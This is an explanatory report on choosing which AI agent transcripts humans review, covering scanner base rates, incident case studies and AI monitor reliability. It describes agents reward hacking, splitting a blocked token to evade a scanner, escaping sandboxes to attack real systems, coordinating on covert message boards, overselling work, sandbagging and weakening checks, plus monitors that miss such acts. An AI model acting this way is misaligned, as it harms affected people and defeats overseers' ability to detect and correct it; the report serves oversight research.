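# Deciding which AI agent transcripts deserve scarce human review

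## Why can people read only a small share of agent transcripts?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, a program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and deal with customers. Each run leaves a transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Researchers also call transcripts logs, traces or trajectories.

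People read transcripts because the outcome of a run doesn't always show how the agent reached it. An agent may cheat to finish its task, or do damage before failing at it. But agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so the companies and institutes that hold them have to triage them by deciding which ones people read and in what order. Often a scanner, a program that flags or scores transcripts, goes through them first. It may be a fixed rule, such as a search for certain error messages, or a second AI model.

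### What a transcript contains

In a study of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described the usual order of messages in a transcript. A system message gives the agent its role, and a user message gives it the task. The model then produces an assistant message with up to three parts: hidden reasoning, commentary and a tool call. If the model calls a tool, the next message contains the tool's output, and the loop repeats until the run ends.

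In an invented example, a company asks an agent to repair its billing program, which fails a test on leap-year invoices. The system message tells the agent to fix the causes of faults and leave the tests alone. The agent opens the code, runs the tests and tries two repairs that fail. Thirty messages in, it reasons that the test checks only one date, 29 February 2028, and that a special rule for that date would be enough to pass. It adds the rule in two lines of code. The test passes and the agent reports in its closing message that the leap-year fault is fixed, but invoices dated 29 February in any other leap year will still be wrong.

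This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. An automatic grader would record a success. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. That is a sensible way to get to know a collection, but in this run the reader would miss the sentence of reasoning and the two lines of code that reveal the reward hacking. The reader also needs the system message, because without its instruction to fix causes, the special rule might look like a clumsy repair. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also say that evaluators need the full instructions and constraints, as well as the actions, to classify reward hacking in general.

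In longer runs, misconduct may be spread across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, so a reviewer who reads only an excerpt may find nothing wrong.

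*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027), which proposes a database of agent records, describes two further complications. Agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, whose records branch off from the main one. Long-running agents also replace earlier messages with summaries to save space, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct what was in the model's context at a given moment.

### Length and number

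UK AISI's study covered 6,390 transcripts. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, UK AISI's summary of the same work, reports that many were as long as an entire novel. At 250 words a minute, reading even 10,000 words takes forty minutes. If every transcript were that long, one person reading forty hours a week would need two years to finish. The institute's researchers read a sample by hand and used programs to get an overview of the whole set.

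Those agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. An agent may now take thousands of actions and process millions of tokens, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 English words and would take about fifty hours to read. Some of that text is repeated, because each new request to the model usually includes the earlier messages. Software can remove much of the repetition, but it can't reduce the number of runs. Zheng and Yang cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where token use by agents grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026.

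People can't read most agent transcripts if there are too many of them or if each one is too long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, had only about 1,300 transcripts to examine, but each was so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in one investigation. At a minute each, a full-time reader would need about 4,000 years to get through them. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for AI scanners for much the same reason. Agents work for longer, and evaluators need tools that let their checking keep up.

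In a hypothetical organisation, agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, 100 of which contain serious misconduct. The organisation's review budget is 1,000 transcripts a week, or one in a thousand. This is generous, since at forty minutes per transcript it keeps about seventeen people reading full time. If these reviewers picked transcripts at random, they would come across one with serious misconduct about every ten weeks.

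### What the reading is for

How an organisation should use its 1,000 readings depends on what it wants from them. The most urgent aim is to stop a harmful incident while someone can still act, so one transcript read in time is more useful than a thousand read a month later. OpenAI built a monitor that follows a run as it happens and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the run should continue.

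Reviewers may also want to estimate how often misconduct happens, perhaps to compare two models or check whether a fix worked. That estimate has to hold for the transcripts they did not read.

Discovery is a looser aim, which means finding kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. When researchers at UK AISI read failed runs by hand, they noticed that one model was typing its refusals into the tool meant for submitting answers. A count then showed that the model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. This was a fault in the evaluation, not misconduct, but reading by hand can also reveal misconduct that a scanner built for known problems may miss. OpenAI likewise found failures during limited internal use that its existing tests had not captured.

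Someone also has to check the scanner. Reviewers can learn how many of its flags are false by reading the transcripts it flagged. They must also sample transcripts it did not flag to learn what it misses, as Dubois and colleagues advise.

The remaining aim of review is deterrence. People who know that someone may read the record have a reason to behave, and so could a model that takes the chance of detection into account. Deterrence works only if every transcript has a real chance of being reviewed. It can also backfire. METR found agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts and responded by researching how to falsify them.

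These aims compete for the same reviewing time. Suppose the organisation worries about agents that delete customers' databases, an example from Kirgis and colleagues. A scanner searches for deletion commands and flags 300 runs. Reviewers who want to limit the damage should read those 300, beginning with the runs still in progress, because a false alarm wastes only a little time but a miss may mean a customer loses their database. Reviewers who want to check the scanner need to read other transcripts. If an agent wiped a database by running a script with an innocent name, the scanner found no deletion command and did not flag the run. Reviewers can find that run only by reading among the other 999,700.

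Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof depends on the kind of claim. A safety finding may need only a few confirmed incidents, so the search should miss as few as possible. Measuring how a behaviour relates to an agent's success takes more care, because both false alarms and misses can distort the result.

### Why most flags are false

Four quantities describe a scanner's performance on the million transcripts. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain the bad conduct, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the scanner catches. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, reports the miss rate, which is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad. Recall and precision are easy to confuse, but a scanner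 that flagged every transcript would have perfect recall and a precision of only 0.01%.

Suppose the organisation uses a scanner with 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The scanner flags 98 of the 100 bad transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of the 10,097 flags are correct, so precision is just under 1%. If reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged transcripts at random, they find about ten of the 100 bad ones.

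The scanner still helps a great deal, since about one in 103 flagged transcripts is bad, compared with one in 10,000 overall. But harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones so heavily that wrongly flagging even 1% of them gives reviewers more than they can read.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*:

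$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

When bad transcripts are very rare compared with false alarms, precision is close to *br*/*f*. Perfect recall would therefore raise the scanner's precision only from 0.97% to 0.99%, while a tenfold cut in the false alarm rate would raise it about ninefold. The table keeps recall at 98% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision | Bad transcripts found by reading up to 1,000 flags at random |
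|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9% | 89 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49.5% | 98 |

At 0.1%, there are about 1,098 flags, and the reviewers can read nearly all of them. Most flags are still false, but that hardly matters any more, and neither does the reading order. At 0.01%, the reviewers finish after 198 transcripts and could read about 800 more.

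Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases. Many scanners give each transcript a score and flag those above a threshold the team chooses, so raising the threshold removes some real cases along with the false alarms. This can still help reviewers find more bad transcripts. A scanner that caught only half of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would let reviewers find about 48, compared with ten for the scanner with 98% recall and a 1% rate. The other 50 bad transcripts would not be flagged. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) set the threshold of their monitor for failed runs by fixing the share of good runs it may flag, at 10% in their main results. When failures are rare, only a small share of the runs it flags are real failures, and they conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for review rather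 than replace the review.

Good test results can hide this problem when bad transcripts are more common in the test than in real use. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people judge evidence without considering how rare the thing it points to is. If half of the transcripts in a test set were bad, the same scanner, with 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, would have a precision of 99%. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations of detectors for agent records. They calculated that one of their own detectors would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs contained attacks.

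And 2% may be far too high. There is no settled base rate for serious misconduct by agents. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI monitors can predict unethical actions before they happen, uses 8%, which is 800 times the rate in the running example. That figure is for malicious requests from users, and it stands in for the rate among models, which is unknown.

Kirgis and colleagues expect that a rare event such as a database deletion will be easy to validate by hand. That is true in an evaluation of 1,000 runs, where a 1% false alarm rate yields ten false flags. But in a week of 1,000,000 runs, the same rate yields nearly 10,000, which is too many to check easily by hand.

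A scanner's false alarm rate also depends on what the harmless transcripts look like. A week with a lot of legitimate security work will set off more false alarms than a week of spreadsheet formatting. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied the share of harmless runs that resemble attacks, and the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

With 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the organisation has 10,097 flagged transcripts and time to read about a tenth of them. If it picks at random, it will leave about 88 of the 98 flagged bad transcripts unread. Two more bad transcripts are among the 989,903 that the scanner did not flag, or many more if the scanner's recall is lower than its makers believe. The organisation must decide which flagged transcripts to read first and whether to use any of its 1,000 readings on unflagged ones.

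## How have laboratories and investigators chosen what to read?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations had to choose which real transcripts to read, and each search began with a rule that set most of them aside. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own old transcripts for similar cases, and outside investigators came to OpenAI to work out what its agents had done.

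### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. The company chose runs in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

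In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve secret text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. So for up to three months nobody acted on the evidence in the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If it had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had only about a 6% chance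 of including any of the six runs involved.

The July review was fast partly because it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look instead of applying the same test to every transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes this choice to the number of transcripts and the wish to disclose quickly. The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The fault seems to lie in how the company assembled the collection for review, because if the January run was never in it, even a flawless reading of the other 141,006 would have missed the incident.

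The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included every transcript from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from training runs, subagents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The company first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the transcripts the scan flagged.

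| Stage | Transcripts | Share of the stage before | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 481,000,000 | | |
| Showed signs of internet access | 9,200,000 | 1.9%, or one in 52 | one in 52 |
| Belonged to the four known incidents | 7 | one in 1.3 million | one in 69 million |

The second search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

A filter that keeps 1.9% of transcripts would still leave the hypothetical organisation with about 19,000 of its 1,000,000 a week, which is 19 times its review budget. At a minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts left in Anthropic's case would take one person about 75 years to review, and the runs in the incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The first stage would have been of little use without an AI model to do the second.

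Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of recall, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The four were also alike in ways that made them easier to find. They all came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and in each the misconduct depended on an open internet connection, which is what the first scan looked for. The second stage was also weak, because an AI monitor reading the model's reasoning in the PyPI case could conclude that the attack was only a simulation.

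The first scan misses harm that leaves no network address in the transcript. The agent that wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028 into a billing program never needed the internet, so its transcript would have been among the 472 million that Claude did not review. Signs of internet access are also of little use to a reviewer when the agent was supposed to have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which the British institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If all 43 transcripts contained web addresses, as seems likely, the first scan would have kept them all without distinguishing those nine from the rest.

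### The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, jointly investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The researchers couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so OpenAI made the first selection of transcripts.

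OpenAI handed over about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. On the second visit, the researchers learned that OpenAI had assembled this set by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", including mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, its internal infrastructure and the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. Such a search is a natural place to start if the aim is to reconstruct a break-in.

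The researchers could test the selection because they had a second record of the same events. The agents had set up an unsanctioned message board inside a shared software cache and posted messages by creating folders with long names. They began these names with "zz", probably because the tool they used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Of about 20 million entries in that part of the cache, about 1.2 million began with "zz", and OpenAI provided all of those.

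The researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the agent traced only three of them to the set of about 285 transcripts, which had been chosen for signs of the attack. OpenAI looked harder and traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The true share was probably a little higher, perhaps 30%, because the tracing missed some transcripts.

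Because of this gap, the researchers left the second visit very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The gap also led them to mistake "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, for a stage in some large project. "PHASEONE" was a name used by more than one agent, one of which had organised the work of hundreds of others.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The same address had been among the indicators for the first set, so the earlier selection presumably covered fewer transcripts or required more than one indicator. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

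The researchers repeated their check with 100 new random messages. An analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more it identified the likely author but not the action, and it could not trace the last message at all. One miss in 100 is compatible with a gap of up to about 5%. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts record slightly less, a bit over 90%, because some break off early and others lost stretches when the agents' containers reset.

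The search was complete only for one message board in one week. Agents also communicated elsewhere, such as by passing files through outside services, though the researchers believe this was a small minority of the traffic. The search would have missed an agent that cheated alone or used only another channel. The scope that OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on did not include whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents.

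### Letting AI agents do the reading

Many of the 1,300 chosen transcripts ran to several million tokens, so the researchers still had to decide which parts to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve sweeps over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, helping other agents or trying to warn a person. The model went through every transcript in stretches short enough to process at once, listed the most relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance or interest. A second agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a report. The researchers read those reports and checked some of the passages they cited. They also read some randomly chosen passages, but an analysis agent had written or selected most of what they read.

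They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analysing the message board. At the same price, the hypothetical organisation would pay about $300,000 a week for its 1,000 transcripts, or $300 million for all one million. Its transcripts would probably be shorter and cheaper to study, but a study this thorough clearly should follow a selection rather than replace it.

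The researchers delegated the reading of the transcripts to analysis agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports. These were often hard to follow and often didn't put the most important findings first. The researchers did not have time to read much of the output of some sweeps, including the ones on large joint projects and on how the agents in the transcripts organised themselves into teams.

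Some of what the researchers read was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking was slow because the researchers often had to read many pages around a snippet of an agent's reasoning to make sense of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which is more worrying for triage. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked by the researchers to review the case, suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents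 on the message board had approved the change. The researchers warn that the anecdotes in their report may therefore be too charitable. Such errors are hard to catch later, because a person who reads only a mild summary has no reason to open the transcript.

The sweeps worked better when they returned few enough hits to check. One sweep searched for agents considering whether to alert a human and returned ten hits, of which between three and six were real. That precision of 30% to 60% does no harm when a reviewer has only ten passages to read. The low count also supports the strong conclusion that agents hardly ever thought of telling anyone, as long as the sweep did not miss many cases.

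The researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Both judgements seem right, so the agents' account is much better than nothing but less certain than one based on direct reading.

### Scoring every session

Anthropic and METR both began with an incident, whereas *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) began with ordinary work and examined how often coding agents misbehave in it. The study, by the research organisation Transluce, used about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An AI judge scored every session with no initial filter, which would not be feasible for 481 million sessions.

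People still decided what the judge should look for. The team read individual sessions and picked two patterns. "Overselling" means the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means the agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. In one case of overselling, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

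To build the judge, the team gave Claude Fable a rough description of each behaviour and annotated transcripts containing it. The model expanded these into a rubric with a definition, a procedure for deciding and worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked. The team reviewed the rubric and rewrote parts by hand. For each session, the judge decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a product.

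In the public collection, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public collection, and the combined rate is about 1.1%. The models, the tasks and the users could all have contributed to the difference, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each one worked on a different, non-random part of the data. The gap suggests that a base rate measured at one organisation may not apply at another.

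The percentages correspond to roughly 180 severe verdicts in the public sessions. A small team can read that many, which is an advantage of studying a modest collection. The team took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases, which makes those cases more believable, but a judge tuned this way will tend to undercount them. The judge also checked for only two behaviours, so an agent that copied customer data to an outside server would have passed both rubrics if it told the user and left the checks alone.

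### Incidents that came to light late

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company did not find out about the tip for more than two months, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* says Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

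Anthropic published the results of its 481-million-transcript search on 9 September, after the tip was sent but before it was discovered. If the Philadelphia run was in that collection, the first stage should have kept it, since the whole task took place on web pages. But the connection itself was allowed, because the model was meant to visit websites. The search was also designed to find break-ins to computer systems, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls cases of this sort significantly less severe than those. A search for stolen credentials could easily have missed a form on a police website. The police and the victim's family may have seen the case as more serious than it ranked on a scale designed for cyberattacks.

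OpenAI's review of its own logs lasted months and produced results in batches. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company disclosed six further incidents on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for raising safety issues. A month later it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, writes that the company rated two of them critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes by late September. With that many episodes, the follow-up also needs triage.

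Some of the evidence came from public web pages rather than a laboratory's transcripts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI may already have found this activity, but it did not disclose it and confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, citing a later Reuters report, says that six sets of outside investigators then identified more than ten further websites that agents had used in the same way, including obscure wikis and text storage sites. OpenAI had not disclosed any of these sites. The investigators could find them without the company's logs because the agents had written on public pages.

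The original alarm at OpenAI came from an outage. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage in the software they were using to communicate, and the security investigation began the next day. Researchers there told METR that their models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

### What each rule could not find

The table applies three of these selection rules to four bad runs. Three of the runs are real, and the fourth, the leap-year shortcut, is invented. The answers follow from what each rule looks for, and nobody ran the comparison as an experiment.

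| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face through the message board | Malicious package on PyPI | False police tip | Leap-year shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of internet access (Anthropic) | Selected | Selected | Selected | Missed |
| Address of the message board (METR) | Selected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rubrics for overselling and monitor evasion (Zhang) | Perhaps | Probably missed | Probably missed | Selected, if the judge notices the shortcut |

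Of the three searches, the message-board search was the best at finding what it was designed to find, although it looks worst in this comparison. It selected nearly all the relevant agents and only about 1,200 transcripts. The search for internet access catches more kinds of misconduct but leaves 9.2 million transcripts to review. An organisation that ran only one of these searches would have a reasonable answer to one question, and could easily mistake it for an answer to whether its agents behave well.

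A bad transcript can also get lost before or after the rule applies. Anthropic's fourth incident seems never to have entered the first collection, so a better scanner would not have helped. Other cases reach a reader who dismisses them. Anthropic describes this happening in its checks on training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. By spring 2026, automated monitors were flagging problems faster than people could handle them. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

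Reviewers cannot detect any of these losses by reading only the selected transcripts. METR could measure what its first set lacked only because the message board was a record that did not depend on how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Anthropic noticed its missing set when staff drew up a list for a different purpose. The company also concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. A log of outgoing connections should have listed every run that reached the internet, including those in the set that the July search missed.

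## How reliable are AI models as first readers?

Anthropic, METR and Transluce all had an AI model scan transcripts before any person read them. The risk depends on what the model misses and how often it raises false alarms. Both vary a good deal with how carefully developers build and test the scanner.

### Building a scanner

Dubois and colleagues follow one scanner through all seven of their steps using Inspect Scout, an open-source transcript analysis tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool includes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to tools that aren't available.

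The team's agents had scored lower than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and the team wanted to know whether something had spoiled the evaluation. It first gathered the logs in a database and removed empty and incomplete runs. A team looking for misconduct should be more hesitant to remove those runs, because an agent that breaks its own environment may leave an empty or incomplete log.

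Next, the researchers read some low-scoring runs and saw agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals that were phrased differently. So the team had an AI model answer a multiple-choice question instead. The four choices were that the agent earnestly tried the task, showed some refusal but made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout.

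A scanner can also return a plain yes or no, a count, a rating on a scale, or a choice between two transcripts. The team preferred four categories because they gave more detail. It had the model read each transcript to the end, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Scout also prompts the model to explain its answer and cite particular messages, so a person can check a flag without rereading everything. In early trials on ten or twenty transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the team changed the prompt to prevent this.

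A researcher then labelled transcripts by hand for comparison. On 400 samples, the scanner's yes-or-no answers had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998, so both precision and recall must have been nearly perfect. Its four-way labels were right 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but credits the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. While checking the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and declared the task unsolvable. It added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the validation set. The second run is a weaker test than the first because the researchers had already seen those transcripts when they changed the definition.

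Refusals are also easy to find, since they were common in these logs and agents often announce them. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broad scanner to collect candidates for people to label. They advise hiding the scanner's answers from the labellers and repeating the whole test whenever the scanner's model changes.

AI judges seem to find much more than fixed rules do. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both on two sets of failed runs. Rules alone found a problem in 25 of 44 runs in one set and 9 of 29 in the other, while AI judges found one in at least 42 of the 44 and at least 21 of the 29. But because every run was a failure, a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

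The cheapest judge cost 11 cents for all 73 runs, or about $1,500 per million runs. To keep costs down, the system cuts each transcript to 50,000 characters, but it keeps the steps that its rules mark as errors. The two lines of code in the leap-year example would not trigger an error, so they might be removed.

### Tests on known misconduct

METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 runs in which an agent cheated unprompted. METR found such runs through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people then checked each one.

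METR also wanted examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but found none in its existing runs beyond a few agents that gave up early. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit out the mentions, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

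METR tested AI monitors on the labelled runs and, for comparison, on 1,014 runs that people had confirmed as harmless. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of METR's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives more exact but second-hand figures of 98% and 71 to 81%. It attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was already METR's best monitor in 2025. If that is right, newer models can't explain the improvement from 87%.

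All the models caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the grading function so that every answer passed. In its reasoning, o3 had written that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. METR describes another run that should have been about as easy to catch but was missed. An agent that had been asked to speed up a program changed the clock so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor, o4-mini, wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers and gave the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion, which would have put it last for anyone reading transcripts in order of score.

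METR also found that its monitors rarely used the values between 0 and 10, which makes their scores less useful for triage. If a scanner gives thousands of transcripts a 10, reviewers can't use the score to decide which to open first.

The recall figures probably overstate how much the scanners catch. "Nearly all the reward hacking" means nearly all the cheating that METR had already found. The sandbagging figure is even weaker evidence, because the edited reasoning often states the intention to sandbag outright. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors caught noticeably less sandbagging, but reward hacking was about as easy to detect because it shows in the code. METR thinks real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case no reader could detect it from a single transcript.

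Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers used METR's prompt to keep the results comparable, and suspect that a different one would have worked. In routine use, if the software records a refusal like this as "no flag", transcripts that need human review could be missed without anyone noticing.

METR chose the 5% false alarm rate because its staff could handle about that many false flags during an evaluation. At that rate, the hypothetical organisation's million transcripts would produce 50,000 false flags a week, or about 500 for every real case. OpenTools reports a much lower ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, about 3% of all transcripts would have to be bad to produce that ratio, which is over 300 times the hypothetical organisation's rate.

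MALT is also too small to show that a scanner is good enough for the organisation. A scanner that raised no false alarms on the 1,014 harmless runs could still have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags a week.

### Where AI readers and people disagree

Models agree with people most when the evidence is in one place. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three AI judges with the majority label from three people on 200 samples from coding agents. Agreement was strong on file reading, damage to the working environment and excessive use of resources. It was weak on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because judging that requires tracking everything the agent did through a long log. Zhang had similar trouble with omissions. Larger models could notice that an agent had called a change ready without starting the required reviews, but only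 by checking the entire transcript, because an omission leaves no line for the scanner to cite.

AI models also tend to agree less with people when categories are vague. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For labels of deceptive behaviour in *Lies We Can See* (2026), kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and an AI judge. But *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports values between 0.11 and 0.43 for categories such as planning and reasoning. The model labelled 22 of 56 steps as planning, while the human annotator labelled 11. This evidence is weak because it comes from one annotator and eight transcripts, and the annotator may have been wrong rather than the model.

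Human judgment is a poor standard for measuring AI models, even on simpler questions. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones and agreed only 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

A judge can also get the average right while getting many individual cases wrong. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on 128 runs and found 148 disagreements over individual grading criteria. The judge was too lenient in 79 and too strict in 69, so the errors nearly cancelled out. Such errors matter little when comparing pass rates, but a reviewer choosing which run to open depends on the individual verdicts.

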